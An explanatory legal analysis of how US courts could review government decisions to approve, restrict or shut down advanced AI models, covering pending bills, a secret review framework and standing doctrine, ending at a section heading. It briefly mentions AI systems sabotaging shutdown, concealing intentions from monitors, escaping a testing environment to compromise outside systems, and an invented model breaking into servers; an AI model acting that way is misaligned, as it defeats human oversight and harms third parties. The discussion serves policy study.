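# Judicial Review and Due Process for Decisions of AI Regulators

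## What powers are at stake, and what does a reviewing court do?

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted within its legal powers, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. In the United States, the default rules come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that governs federal agencies' procedures and lists the grounds on which courts set their actions aside. Courts have long applied it to decisions about power plants, medicines and broadcasters. In 2026 federal agencies began to make comparable decisions about which advanced AI models a company may release, and to whom. Congress is considering bills that would give agencies much wider powers, including the power to switch a model off.

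### Four kinds of decision

Approval before release gives an official the final decision on whether the public gets a model at all. No US statute provides for it. The government instead runs a review framework for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The framework grew out of an executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. The order asked developers to volunteer their models for cyber capability benchmarking and to give access up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill*.

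In practice, the request has been hard to refuse. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview because the government asked it to, and prepared a broad launch once the administration gave what Axios called the green light. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, sees this as formalising government approval for frontier releases. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

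Proposals in Congress have moved in the same direction. IAPP's *A view from DC* described a June 2026 House draft that relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over release. By December, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

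A power to ban or restrict deployment applies to a model that a company already offers or would otherwise be free to offer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's new models for a time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congress designed export controls to govern goods and know-how that leave the country or reach foreign nationals, so they are an awkward fit for judgements about model safety.

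The purpose-built alternative, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still a bill. Section 8 of its July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill treats any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations as a frontier model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the bill lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

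The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a foreseeable risk could qualify years before it harms anybody. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or channels of access. Unless the Secretary provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis, and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding.

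Emergency shutdown is the subject of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which dates from the same month. It would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to determine that a "covered incident" had already occurred. The bill lists four:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
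- concealment by the system of "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Events during structured testing do not count. Only the second item requires a minimum level of harm, so a developer could face a shutdown order over concealment that harmed no one. A court might have to decide what it means for software to conceal an intention. The response must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The bill covers systems whose computing cost exceeds $100 million, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, though the department could change both limits by rule.

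Listing a company as a security risk leaves its model on the market but closes off government business. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code already lets the Secretary of Defense keep a supplier out of contracts for sensitive military systems to reduce "supply chain risk", roughly the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert the system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 extends similar powers to other agencies and allows orders that exclude a supplier, or remove its products, across much of the government. Anthropic went to court over a listing of this kind in 2026. A listed supplier can also lose private business, since firms that sell to the government may drop it too.

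### Statutes, rules and orders

The United States has no counterpart to the European Union's AI Act, and in early December 2026 no AI bill in Congress was close to becoming law. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and its cosponsors include Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another cosponsor, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, pressed in September for a committee vote and for new language on containing models. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee and none that had reached the House floor.

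Trahan then reworked the bill. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of a section-by-section summary on 19 November, and Hashim and colleagues were comparing the revised bill with its rivals by 4 December. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The new version leaves stronger state laws in force, whereas the July text would have barred states from imposing their own disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was in committee when PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* summarised it. The SAFE AI Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, is only a discussion draft. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

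If one of these bills became law, agencies would apply it through rules and orders. A rule sets a general requirement for the future, and an agency normally has to publish a draft and take public comment on it. An order determines a particular party's legal position, and under the APA, granting or refusing a licence counts as an order. The July FRONTIER Act would use both. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write rules on the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) calls this power "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". The Secretary would issue emergency orders against named developers.

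A challenger can attack a statute only as unconstitutional, but can attack a rule or an order either as unconstitutional or as going beyond the statute. The federal review framework is hard to classify as any of these because it has no statute of its own and no published rule behind it. A developer that agrees to hold back a model is responding to a request, so there may be no order for a court to set aside.

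### A challenge from start to finish

An invented case illustrates the stages. A widely used model, while running a routine task for a customer, breaks into another company's servers. A federal agency with power to suspend models orders the developer to stop all deployment the same day. The agency's written reasons rely partly on the developer's incident report and partly on classified tests in which a government laboratory found that the model could repeat the attack. The developer replies that it has fixed the fault and that the laboratory tested a version without the usual safeguards. A hospital also objects, because it uses the model to read scans and catch dangerous drug combinations, had no part in the incident, and has no substitute ready.

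To bring a case, the developer and the hospital must each show standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The developer can point to an order addressed to it and to lost sales, while the hospital is injured indirectly, through its supplier. A statute can also exclude or restrict review, which lawyers call preclusion, or send every case to one court. The FRONTIER Act would send challenges to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The AI Kill Switch Act would send them to the appeals court above it, the D.C. Circuit, at the request of the "covered entity" under the order. That bill would require the developer to warn users, as far as practicable, how an order might affect them, but it would give the hospital no express right to contest an order.

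Courts normally wait for final agency action, a decision that ends the agency's deliberation and has legal consequences. A letter announcing an investigation would not qualify, but the suspension order, which takes effect the day the developer receives it, ordinarily would. Congress can define final agency action differently. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional order is not final agency action, even if it has taken the whole model off the market.

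The court then judges the decision on the administrative record, the documents that were before the agency when it decided. Judges do not usually hear rival experts or commission tests, and an agency cannot defend its decision with reasons it thought of afterwards. When an agency acts quickly, the record tends to contain little. In the invented case, it contains the incident report, the classified results and whatever the developer managed to submit, if anything, before the order was issued.

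The APA lets a court set an agency's action aside on several grounds. The suspension order might exceed the agency's statutory power, if the break-in was not the sort of incident the statute covers. The agency might have skipped a required step, such as a written finding, or breached the Constitution. The decision might also be arbitrary and capricious, which a court judges by checking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and connected the facts to its choice. Here the developer would argue that the agency ignored the repair, and the hospital would argue that nobody weighed the risk to patients. The standard of review is how much the court defers to the agency on each point. The FRONTIER Act adopts the arbitrary-and-capricious wording for final orders. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies no standard, so the APA's defaults would presumably apply.

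Because litigation can take many months, a challenger usually asks at once for a stay, an order that suspends the decision while the challenge is pending. Courts consider how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair, and how a stay would affect other people and the public. Under the July FRONTIER Act, filing suit would not by itself suspend an order, though the court would have to set a timetable within 10 days. Since a final order lasts 90 days at a time, the ruling on a stay could well decide the matter in practice.

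A challenger who wins will often obtain vacatur, which means the court sets the action aside and it no longer binds anyone. The court commonly returns the matter to the agency, which may issue the same order again with better reasons or evidence. The court does not declare the model safe. The APA does not provide money damages, so a victory would not restore the developer's lost revenue or repay the hospital for months of manual checking.

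### Appeals inside the agency and due process claims

The developer has two other ways to challenge a decision, both distinct from judicial review under the APA. In an appeal inside the agency, officials are asked to change their own decision, and they can examine its substance more closely than a court normally would. The July FRONTIER Act offers an expedited hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The AI Kill Switch Act offers a petition for reconsideration, on a timetable of days. Neither process is independent, because the department that issued the order also decides the appeal, and the Secretary would choose any hearing officer under the FRONTIER Act.

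A due process claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires notice and a fair chance to respond when the government takes away liberty or property. The claim concerns how the agency treated the developer, whatever the merits of the order, so a developer that never learned the case against it could win even if the classified tests were sound. Congress can narrow the developer's other claims, which rest on the APA, by ordinary statute, but it cannot override the Fifth Amendment that way.

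### Unchecked power and late orders

One of the two dangers that review has to balance is unchecked power over a technology that other people's work depends on. An official who can suspend a model can also use the threat to punish a company or favour its rival, or can misread a test, and customers bear much of the harm. Few developers would defy an order while contesting it, because violations of a FRONTIER Act order would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison. As a safeguard, the July text would make section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an attempt to bypass it. An agency that gave another reason, such as foreign policy, might still escape that limit.

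The other danger is a safety order that comes too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act argues that no law now guarantees that a developer can shut down a system that escapes human control (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*). Software can do a lot of damage in the time a court needs to read the briefs. In the invented case, a judge who stays the suspension order for three weeks lets the hospital use its scan-reader again but, if the classified tests were right, also leaves the model able to break into other people's servers during that time.

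## Can decisions about AI models be kept out of court?

Officials can avoid or limit judicial review of a decision about an AI model by asking the company to hold the model back, which leaves no order to review, or by acting under a statute that limits or excludes review. In June 2026 the federal government did both within two weeks. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, most likely under an export-control law that Congress has exempted from the APA, and then persuaded OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 without any public order. No court ruled on either decision.

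### The unpublished framework

The June order behind the framework is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, President Trump cited the Constitution and laws in general as his authority, but no particular statute. The Director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The order does not authorize mandatory licensing (section 3(c)) or give anyone a right to enforce against the government (section 5(c)).

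The 30 days of government access end when the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together, rather than when the public gets it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves.

The government acted against particular models before it had finished the framework. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix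 a flaw in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Commerce later let unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted all the controls on 30 June.

OpenAI then agreed to slow the release of GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The company objected mildly in public, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*).

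Agencies completed the framework by 1 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials walked selected companies through it on 4 August and planned not to show it to anyone outside the process. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right later asked for the framework to be published.

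Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly through people whom officials briefed. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects the press reports. A covered model is a closed system whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, though the framework apparently doesn't clearly define either element. During the government's 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with restricted access even for the developer's employees. Models that anyone can download are exempt.

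The administration still relies on voluntary arrangements. On 3 December, its AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including one for hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)).

### The suit for disclosure

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework. It used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. The group sued on 1 September, arguing in its *Complaint* (2026) that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify."

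The first release, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages of almost solid redaction. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from it except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. On 30 October the government told the group that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

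- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a draft executive order from May, the only record that the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority;
- 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model.

Some of the government's grounds look weak. It invokes FOIA's national-security exemption for the framework, but that exemption protects only properly classified records. In August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, telling reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government also claims the exemption for internal deliberation, but since *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) agencies have not been able to use that exemption to withhold a policy they have adopted. The privilege for presidential communications may serve the government better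 because it is broader and can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these grounds when it reported the reply in early November.

A win for Protect Democracy would make the text public. It would not allow the judge to suspend or change the framework, because FOIA covers only access to records.

### Is there a decision to challenge?

A direct challenge under the APA would have to meet the Supreme Court's two-part test for final agency action, from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must complete the agency's decision-making process, and it must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. In that case, ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon sued over a wildlife agency's opinion that a federal reservoir project endangered two species of fish. Although the opinion was nominally advice to the project's operator, the Court treated it as final because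 the operator could lawfully harm the fish only if it followed its conditions.

The framework probably passes the first part of the test, since officials have described it as complete. The second part is much harder to pass, because a developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, and its legal position is the same before and after officials ask it to wait. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Norton* (2005), the D.C. Circuit refused to review a wildlife agency's recommended methods for butterfly surveys, although builders argued that they had little choice but to use them. The government would argue that courts should likewise refuse to hear a challenge to a 30-day review.

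A legal challenge to the messages to AI labs about trusted partners is more promising. A company missing from the list could argue that each message determined who would get a model early. The government would answer that the developer grants the access and officials merely advise. Altman's remark about customer-by-customer approval would weaken that answer. However, the excluded company would first have to find out that the message existed.

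The APA's publication duties do not help much either. Agencies must publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register, and they cannot use an unpublished one against a person who had no actual notice of it. Companies that officials briefed had notice, so this protection does not cover them. A start-up that lost early access under criteria it had never seen would have a better argument. But FOIA's exemptions also apply to the duty to publish, so the government could cite national security again.

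The APA's public-comment requirement does not cover statements of policy, and the government would call a voluntary framework a statement of policy. Even a plaintiff who wins a FOIA suit may get only a copy of the records, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Kennecott Utah Copper v. Department of the Interior* (1996) that FOIA lets a judge order an agency to give records to the person who asked for them, but not to publish them.

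### Pressure presented as a request

A claim that officials coerced a company in breach of the First Amendment does not require final agency action. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. It had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but police officers visited the distributor to ask what it had done, and the distributor stopped selling the titles. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. The publishers brought the case, not the distributor, so others can sometimes sue even when the company that officials pressured complies.

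The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim go ahead. They considered Vullo's power over the insurer, the wording and tone of her communications, whether they referred to adverse consequences, and whether the insurer understood them as a threat.

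OpenAI would have had an argument on those factors. Commerce had shut off a competitor's models two weeks earlier, after the competitor refused a request, and Altman announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news". But both precedents concern officials who wanted to suppress particular speech or views. The Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing a model is speech at all, and a request to delay one because it is good at hacking is not obviously aimed at anyone's opinions. A company would have a much stronger claim if officials had made release depend on changes to a model's political answers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises that possibility but offers no evidence that this has happened.

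### Why companies may not sue

A company with a good case may still decide not to sue. OpenAI waited about twelve days for approval of the wider launch, and no lawsuit would have ended so soon. OpenAI would also need the same officials' approval for its next model. The James Madison Institute argues that the government can extract concessions from a lab when a model needs only the government's consent to start earning revenue. The Center for American Progress adds that OpenAI had seen how the administration treated Anthropic.

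The leading developers may also have the least reason to challenge the framework, although they are best placed to do so. Just Security argues that they gain more from access to officials than they would from formal rules, because trusted-partner status can protect their lead over smaller competitors.

Customers have different interests from AI developers. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology firm that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued to have the Anthropic order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week after the filing, and Legion dropped the case (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). If the plaintiff continues the case, a court can sometimes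 rule on an order that has already lapsed, provided that such orders are too brief to litigate and the same party is likely to face another.

Companies do sue when the loss is large enough. Anthropic sued the Department of War for excluding it from the department's supply chain, even though it would later need other officials' goodwill for its releases.

### How Congress can limit review

US courts presume that Congress wants agency decisions to be open to review, but Congress can override the presumption in several ways. The most drastic is to bar review entirely. For example, the President may block or unwind a foreign takeover that threatens national security, and by statute, that decision "shall not be subject to judicial review". Congress could copy that wording into an AI statute. The bar did not, however, stop the D.C. Circuit from hearing an investor's due process claim in *Ralls*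 (2014).

Courts generally interpret a statute that bars judicial review as still allowing constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed a technician after he disclosed that he was gay. The statute let the Director dismiss any employee whenever he considered it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The Supreme Court held that this left judges no standard to apply under the APA, so the technician could not challenge his dismissal as arbitrary, but he could still challenge it as unconstitutional. The Court said that Congress would have to exclude constitutional claims in clear words, and that even then there would be a serious question whether it had the power to do so.

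Another method, which lawyers call channelling, is to require every challenge to go to one court within a short deadline. The leading case is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Under the wartime Emergency Price Control Act, a seller who objected to a price limit had 60 days to protest to the Price Administrator and could then go to a special court, which could not suspend the limit in the meantime. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, did neither and sold beef above the limit. The judge at his criminal trial could not consider whether the limit was valid. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three because he had had a reasonable opportunity to object earlier. Justice Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress cannot make a court convict people while forbidding it to examine the rule they broke.

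The Court limited the effect of such schemes in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). It held that a party to a civil enforcement case may argue that the agency misread the statute even after the deadline for challenging the agency's order has passed, unless Congress has expressly ruled that out. An AI statute would therefore need explicit language to produce the result in *Yakus*.

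The law on supply-chain exclusions is a current example of channelling. Under section 1327 of title 41 of the US Code, a company has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the exclusion. The company loses little by this restriction, since the D.C. Circuit considered both statutory and constitutional arguments in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) before upholding the exclusion.

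Only a party that the agency has notified has the right to petition, so channelling may keep everybody else, including customers, out of court entirely. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), Congress had given milk handlers a way to challenge federal price orders, but the statute did not mention consumers. The Supreme Court inferred that Congress had meant to exclude them. A court could draw the same inference about the hospital from the AI Kill Switch Act, which provides for review only when the company under the order requests it.

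Finally, Congress can exempt a whole programme from the APA. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of Commerce's export-control functions from both the APA's procedures and its grounds of review. Commerce's powers are wide and include listing controlled items and foreign persons and restricting exports, as the federal district court in Washington set out in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies such a letter as the likely basis of the June order. Moloney (2025) studied Commerce's list of restricted foreign parties and found that the listings often lack transparency and receive limited review.

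The letter to Anthropic would easily have passed the *Bennett* test for finality, but finality did not matter because the APA was excluded. Anthropic or Legion could have raised constitutional claims or argued that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers. In the FedEx appeal in 2022, the D.C. Circuit held that the second argument requires a violation of a clear and mandatory prohibition. The Supreme Court has compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a last-second long throw in American football. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely is an export, but under this test, showing that an order rests on a doubtful reading of the statute is not enough to defeat it.

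### Decisions by the President

The APA applies only to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency. Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress because of a decision about where to count federal employees overseas. The Commerce Secretary's census report could not be reviewed under the APA either, because it was not final until the President, who could still change the figures, sent them to Congress. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), opponents of closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard lost for a similar reason. The Court added that a President does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding the authority a statute gives him. This ruled out much of the remaining scope for suing over a President's decisions, since the claims still available are mainly constitutional.

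Plaintiffs can often challenge a presidential decision by suing the officials who carry it out. In 1952, steel companies defeated President Truman's seizure of their mills by suing the Commerce Secretary. The current AI bills give shutdown powers to departmental secretaries, so the APA would apply unless Congress excluded it.

The framework is less clear-cut. Several departments designed it, but the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the Executive Office of the President, handles the labs' lists of proposed partners. Protect Democracy maintains that this office is an agency. The D.C. Circuit held in a 1996 records case that the National Security Council is not an agency, because it mainly advises the President. If the White House moved the reviews to the council, FOIA would not cover the council's records of them, and an APA suit would be harder to bring.

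### Clauses that exclude review in the United Kingdom

UK courts give ordinary legal challenges more protection than US courts do. In *Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1969), a British company had lost mining property in Egypt, and a public commission refused it compensation. A statute barred courts from questioning the commission's determinations. The House of Lords found that the commission had misread the rules on who qualified. It held that a decision based on such an error was not legally a "determination", so the statute did not protect it from review.

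Parliament later wrote a stronger clause to protect the decisions of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, from court review. The clause covered even decisions about the tribunal's own jurisdiction. In *Privacy International* (2019), a case about warrants for government hacking, the Supreme Court held by four to three that the clause was still not clear enough to exclude review for legal error. A US court could not have reviewed a comparable error by Commerce under the APA, because Congress's exemption for export controls is unmistakable.

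Parliament has had more success with narrow clauses. A 2022 Act stops most challenges to a tribunal's refusal of permission to appeal, with exceptions for bad faith and serious procedural unfairness. The Court of Appeal enforced it in 2023. UK courts also uphold short deadlines. In *Ex parte Ostler* (1976), the Court of Appeal applied a six-week limit to a man who said he had learned of a secret deal behind a road scheme only after the deadline.

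### Is an AI emergency a reason to exclude the courts?

The main argument for keeping these decisions out of court is that a single judge's stay could put a dangerous model back online for everyone while the case is pending. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Yakus*, reasoning that if courts had suspended price limits during litigation, no later ruling could have undone the inflation. A shutdown order may also rest on classified tests that a judge is poorly placed to question.

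But the wartime statute dealt with that danger by forbidding temporary suspensions, while still letting sellers get a ruling on whether the limits were lawful. An AI statute could likewise let an order take effect at once, restrict stays and require one court to decide within weeks. The supply-chain law already has some of these features. In an urgent case, the head of a department can exclude a supplier before giving it notice and a chance to respond, which must follow as soon as practicable. The D.C. Circuit's review left Anthropic's exclusion in place, but one case is little evidence of how often review would obstruct a justified order.

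The June export order shows the problem with having no court ruling. Sacks said the flaw in Fable's safeguards could have produced a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the flaw exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and critics suspected retaliation. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, before any judge had examined the evidence, the motive or the legal basis. Commerce could therefore send another company the same letter on the same reasoning.

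The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants judicial review to apply whichever legal authority the government uses. Officials can often choose between several powers, so strong rights of review in a new AI statute would do little to protect a developer if the government could send an export-control letter or make a private request instead.

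## Who may challenge a decision?

A developer under a shutdown order can almost always challenge it in court, but someone who thinks a regulator approved a dangerous model usually can't challenge the approval, at least in a US federal court, even if it was unlawful. The difference comes from the law of standing. Federal courts derive it from Article III of the Constitution, which limits them to deciding "cases" and "controversies".

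Under the leading case, *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal and either actual or imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the conduct at issue, and a favourable ruling must be likely to remedy it. The plaintiffs in *Lujan* were conservationists who objected to a rule that excused federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects abroad. One member had looked for crocodiles in Egypt, and another for elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. Both meant to go back but had set no date, so the Supreme Court held that they had not shown an imminent injury and the case could not proceed.

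The Court added that a party who is the object of a government action will usually meet this test easily. A plaintiff who complains about how the government treated somebody else will find it much harder to meet.

### Developers, rivals and customers

For the developer, the test is close to a formality, because vacatur would lift the order and let sales resume.

Whether a rival can sue depends on its complaint. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), data-processing firms challenged a ruling that let banks sell the same service, and the Supreme Court accepted new competition as an injury. A lab could likewise claim that it was injured by a lax approval that put a competitor's model on the market. But under the APA, a plaintiff's interest must also arguably fall within the "zone of interests" that the statute protects. In 1988, the D.C. Circuit found that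 companies selling advanced waste treatment failed this test when they sought stricter waste rules, because Congress had not passed the law to bring them customers. A lab that wants a competitor's model held back for safety reasons could face the same objection.

A rival has a stronger claim to standing if it complains of unequal treatment. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model as a "trusted partner" while denying it to the Democratic National Committee. In a 1993 case about city contracts in Jacksonville, the Supreme Court held that losing the chance to compete on equal terms is itself an injury, so the excluded party need not prove that it would otherwise have won.

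A customer's challenge depends on how the developer would respond to a change in the regulator's decision. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had let California require carmakers to cut their fleets' emissions and sell more electric cars. Fuel producers sued because drivers would buy less petrol. The government replied that carmakers might make the same electric cars without the rule because people now wanted them. The Court let the case proceed by seven votes to two. It relied on economic common sense, did not require sworn statements from carmakers, and noted that even a small increase in fuel sales would count as a remedy.

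A hospital that loses its scan-reading model has fewer causal steps to prove than the fuel producers had, because its supplier stops serving it as soon as the order takes effect. An American customer would have had more difficulty proving causation under the June export order. Commerce had barred only foreign nationals, so the government could have argued that Anthropic was responsible for the wider withdrawal. Courts accept an injury caused by a third party's choice if that choice was a predictable response to the government's action, and Anthropic's probably was, given the 90-minute deadline. Even with standing, however, the hospital could not obtain review under a statute that reserves it for the company under the order.

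### People who fear an approved model

The fourth challenger is a citizen who thinks an approval was reckless. *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows the obstacles this person faces. Doctors who opposed abortion challenged decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. They didn't prescribe the drug, and the FDA required nothing of them. They argued that they would end up treating other doctors' patients for complications, which would take up their time and might force them to act against their conscience.

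The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case because federal law already let the doctors refuse to take part in abortions and the rest of the causal chain was too speculative. Medical associations had also sued, citing the money they had spent studying and opposing the drug, but the Court answered that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The Court added that it did not matter if nobody else could sue, since some disputes belong to the political process.

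Together, the two decisions favour challengers who lose money over those who raise safety concerns. The fuel producers could sue over a small loss of revenue, but the doctors could not sue over predicted medical emergencies. Justice Jackson, dissenting in *Diamond*, warned that the ruling would feed a perception that moneyed interests have an easier time at the Court than ordinary citizens. However, the fuel producers' injury was more predictable, because California's rule was meant to reduce petrol sales.

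One federal court has applied these principles to fears about AI. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a suit by Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who wanted OpenAI's products kept out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. The judge noted that the complaint said only that jobs "could" disappear and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not create a personal stake in the case. It was also unclear what an order against OpenAI would remedy, since comparable companies could still operate in Hawaii. The judge quoted a California judge's advice to earlier plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting," but let Hunt amend most of the claims.

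The requirement applies to powerful plaintiffs too. ELR's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026) reports that another judge of the same court rejected the federal government's attempt to stop Hawaii from suing fossil-fuel companies, because the government's claimed injury depended on a guess about how a suit that Hawaii had not yet filed would end.

A plaintiff who has already spent money because of an approval has a better chance of being allowed to sue. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Agriculture Department had cleared a genetically modified alfalfa, and conventional growers had to test their crops for the modified gene. The Supreme Court accepted the cost of testing as an injury, whether or not contamination ever occurred. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it did not accept what lawyers and journalists had spent to avoid possible government surveillance, because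 they could not show that the surveillance was coming. If a regulator approved a model that is good at hacking and a hospital bought stronger defences in response, the hospital would rely on *Geertson* and the government would cite *Clapper*. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make the hospital's spending look more like the growers'.

Past harm may not be enough to let someone challenge a decision. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. If a model broke into a company's servers, the company would face the same problem in suing to overturn the model's approval.

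### A lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000

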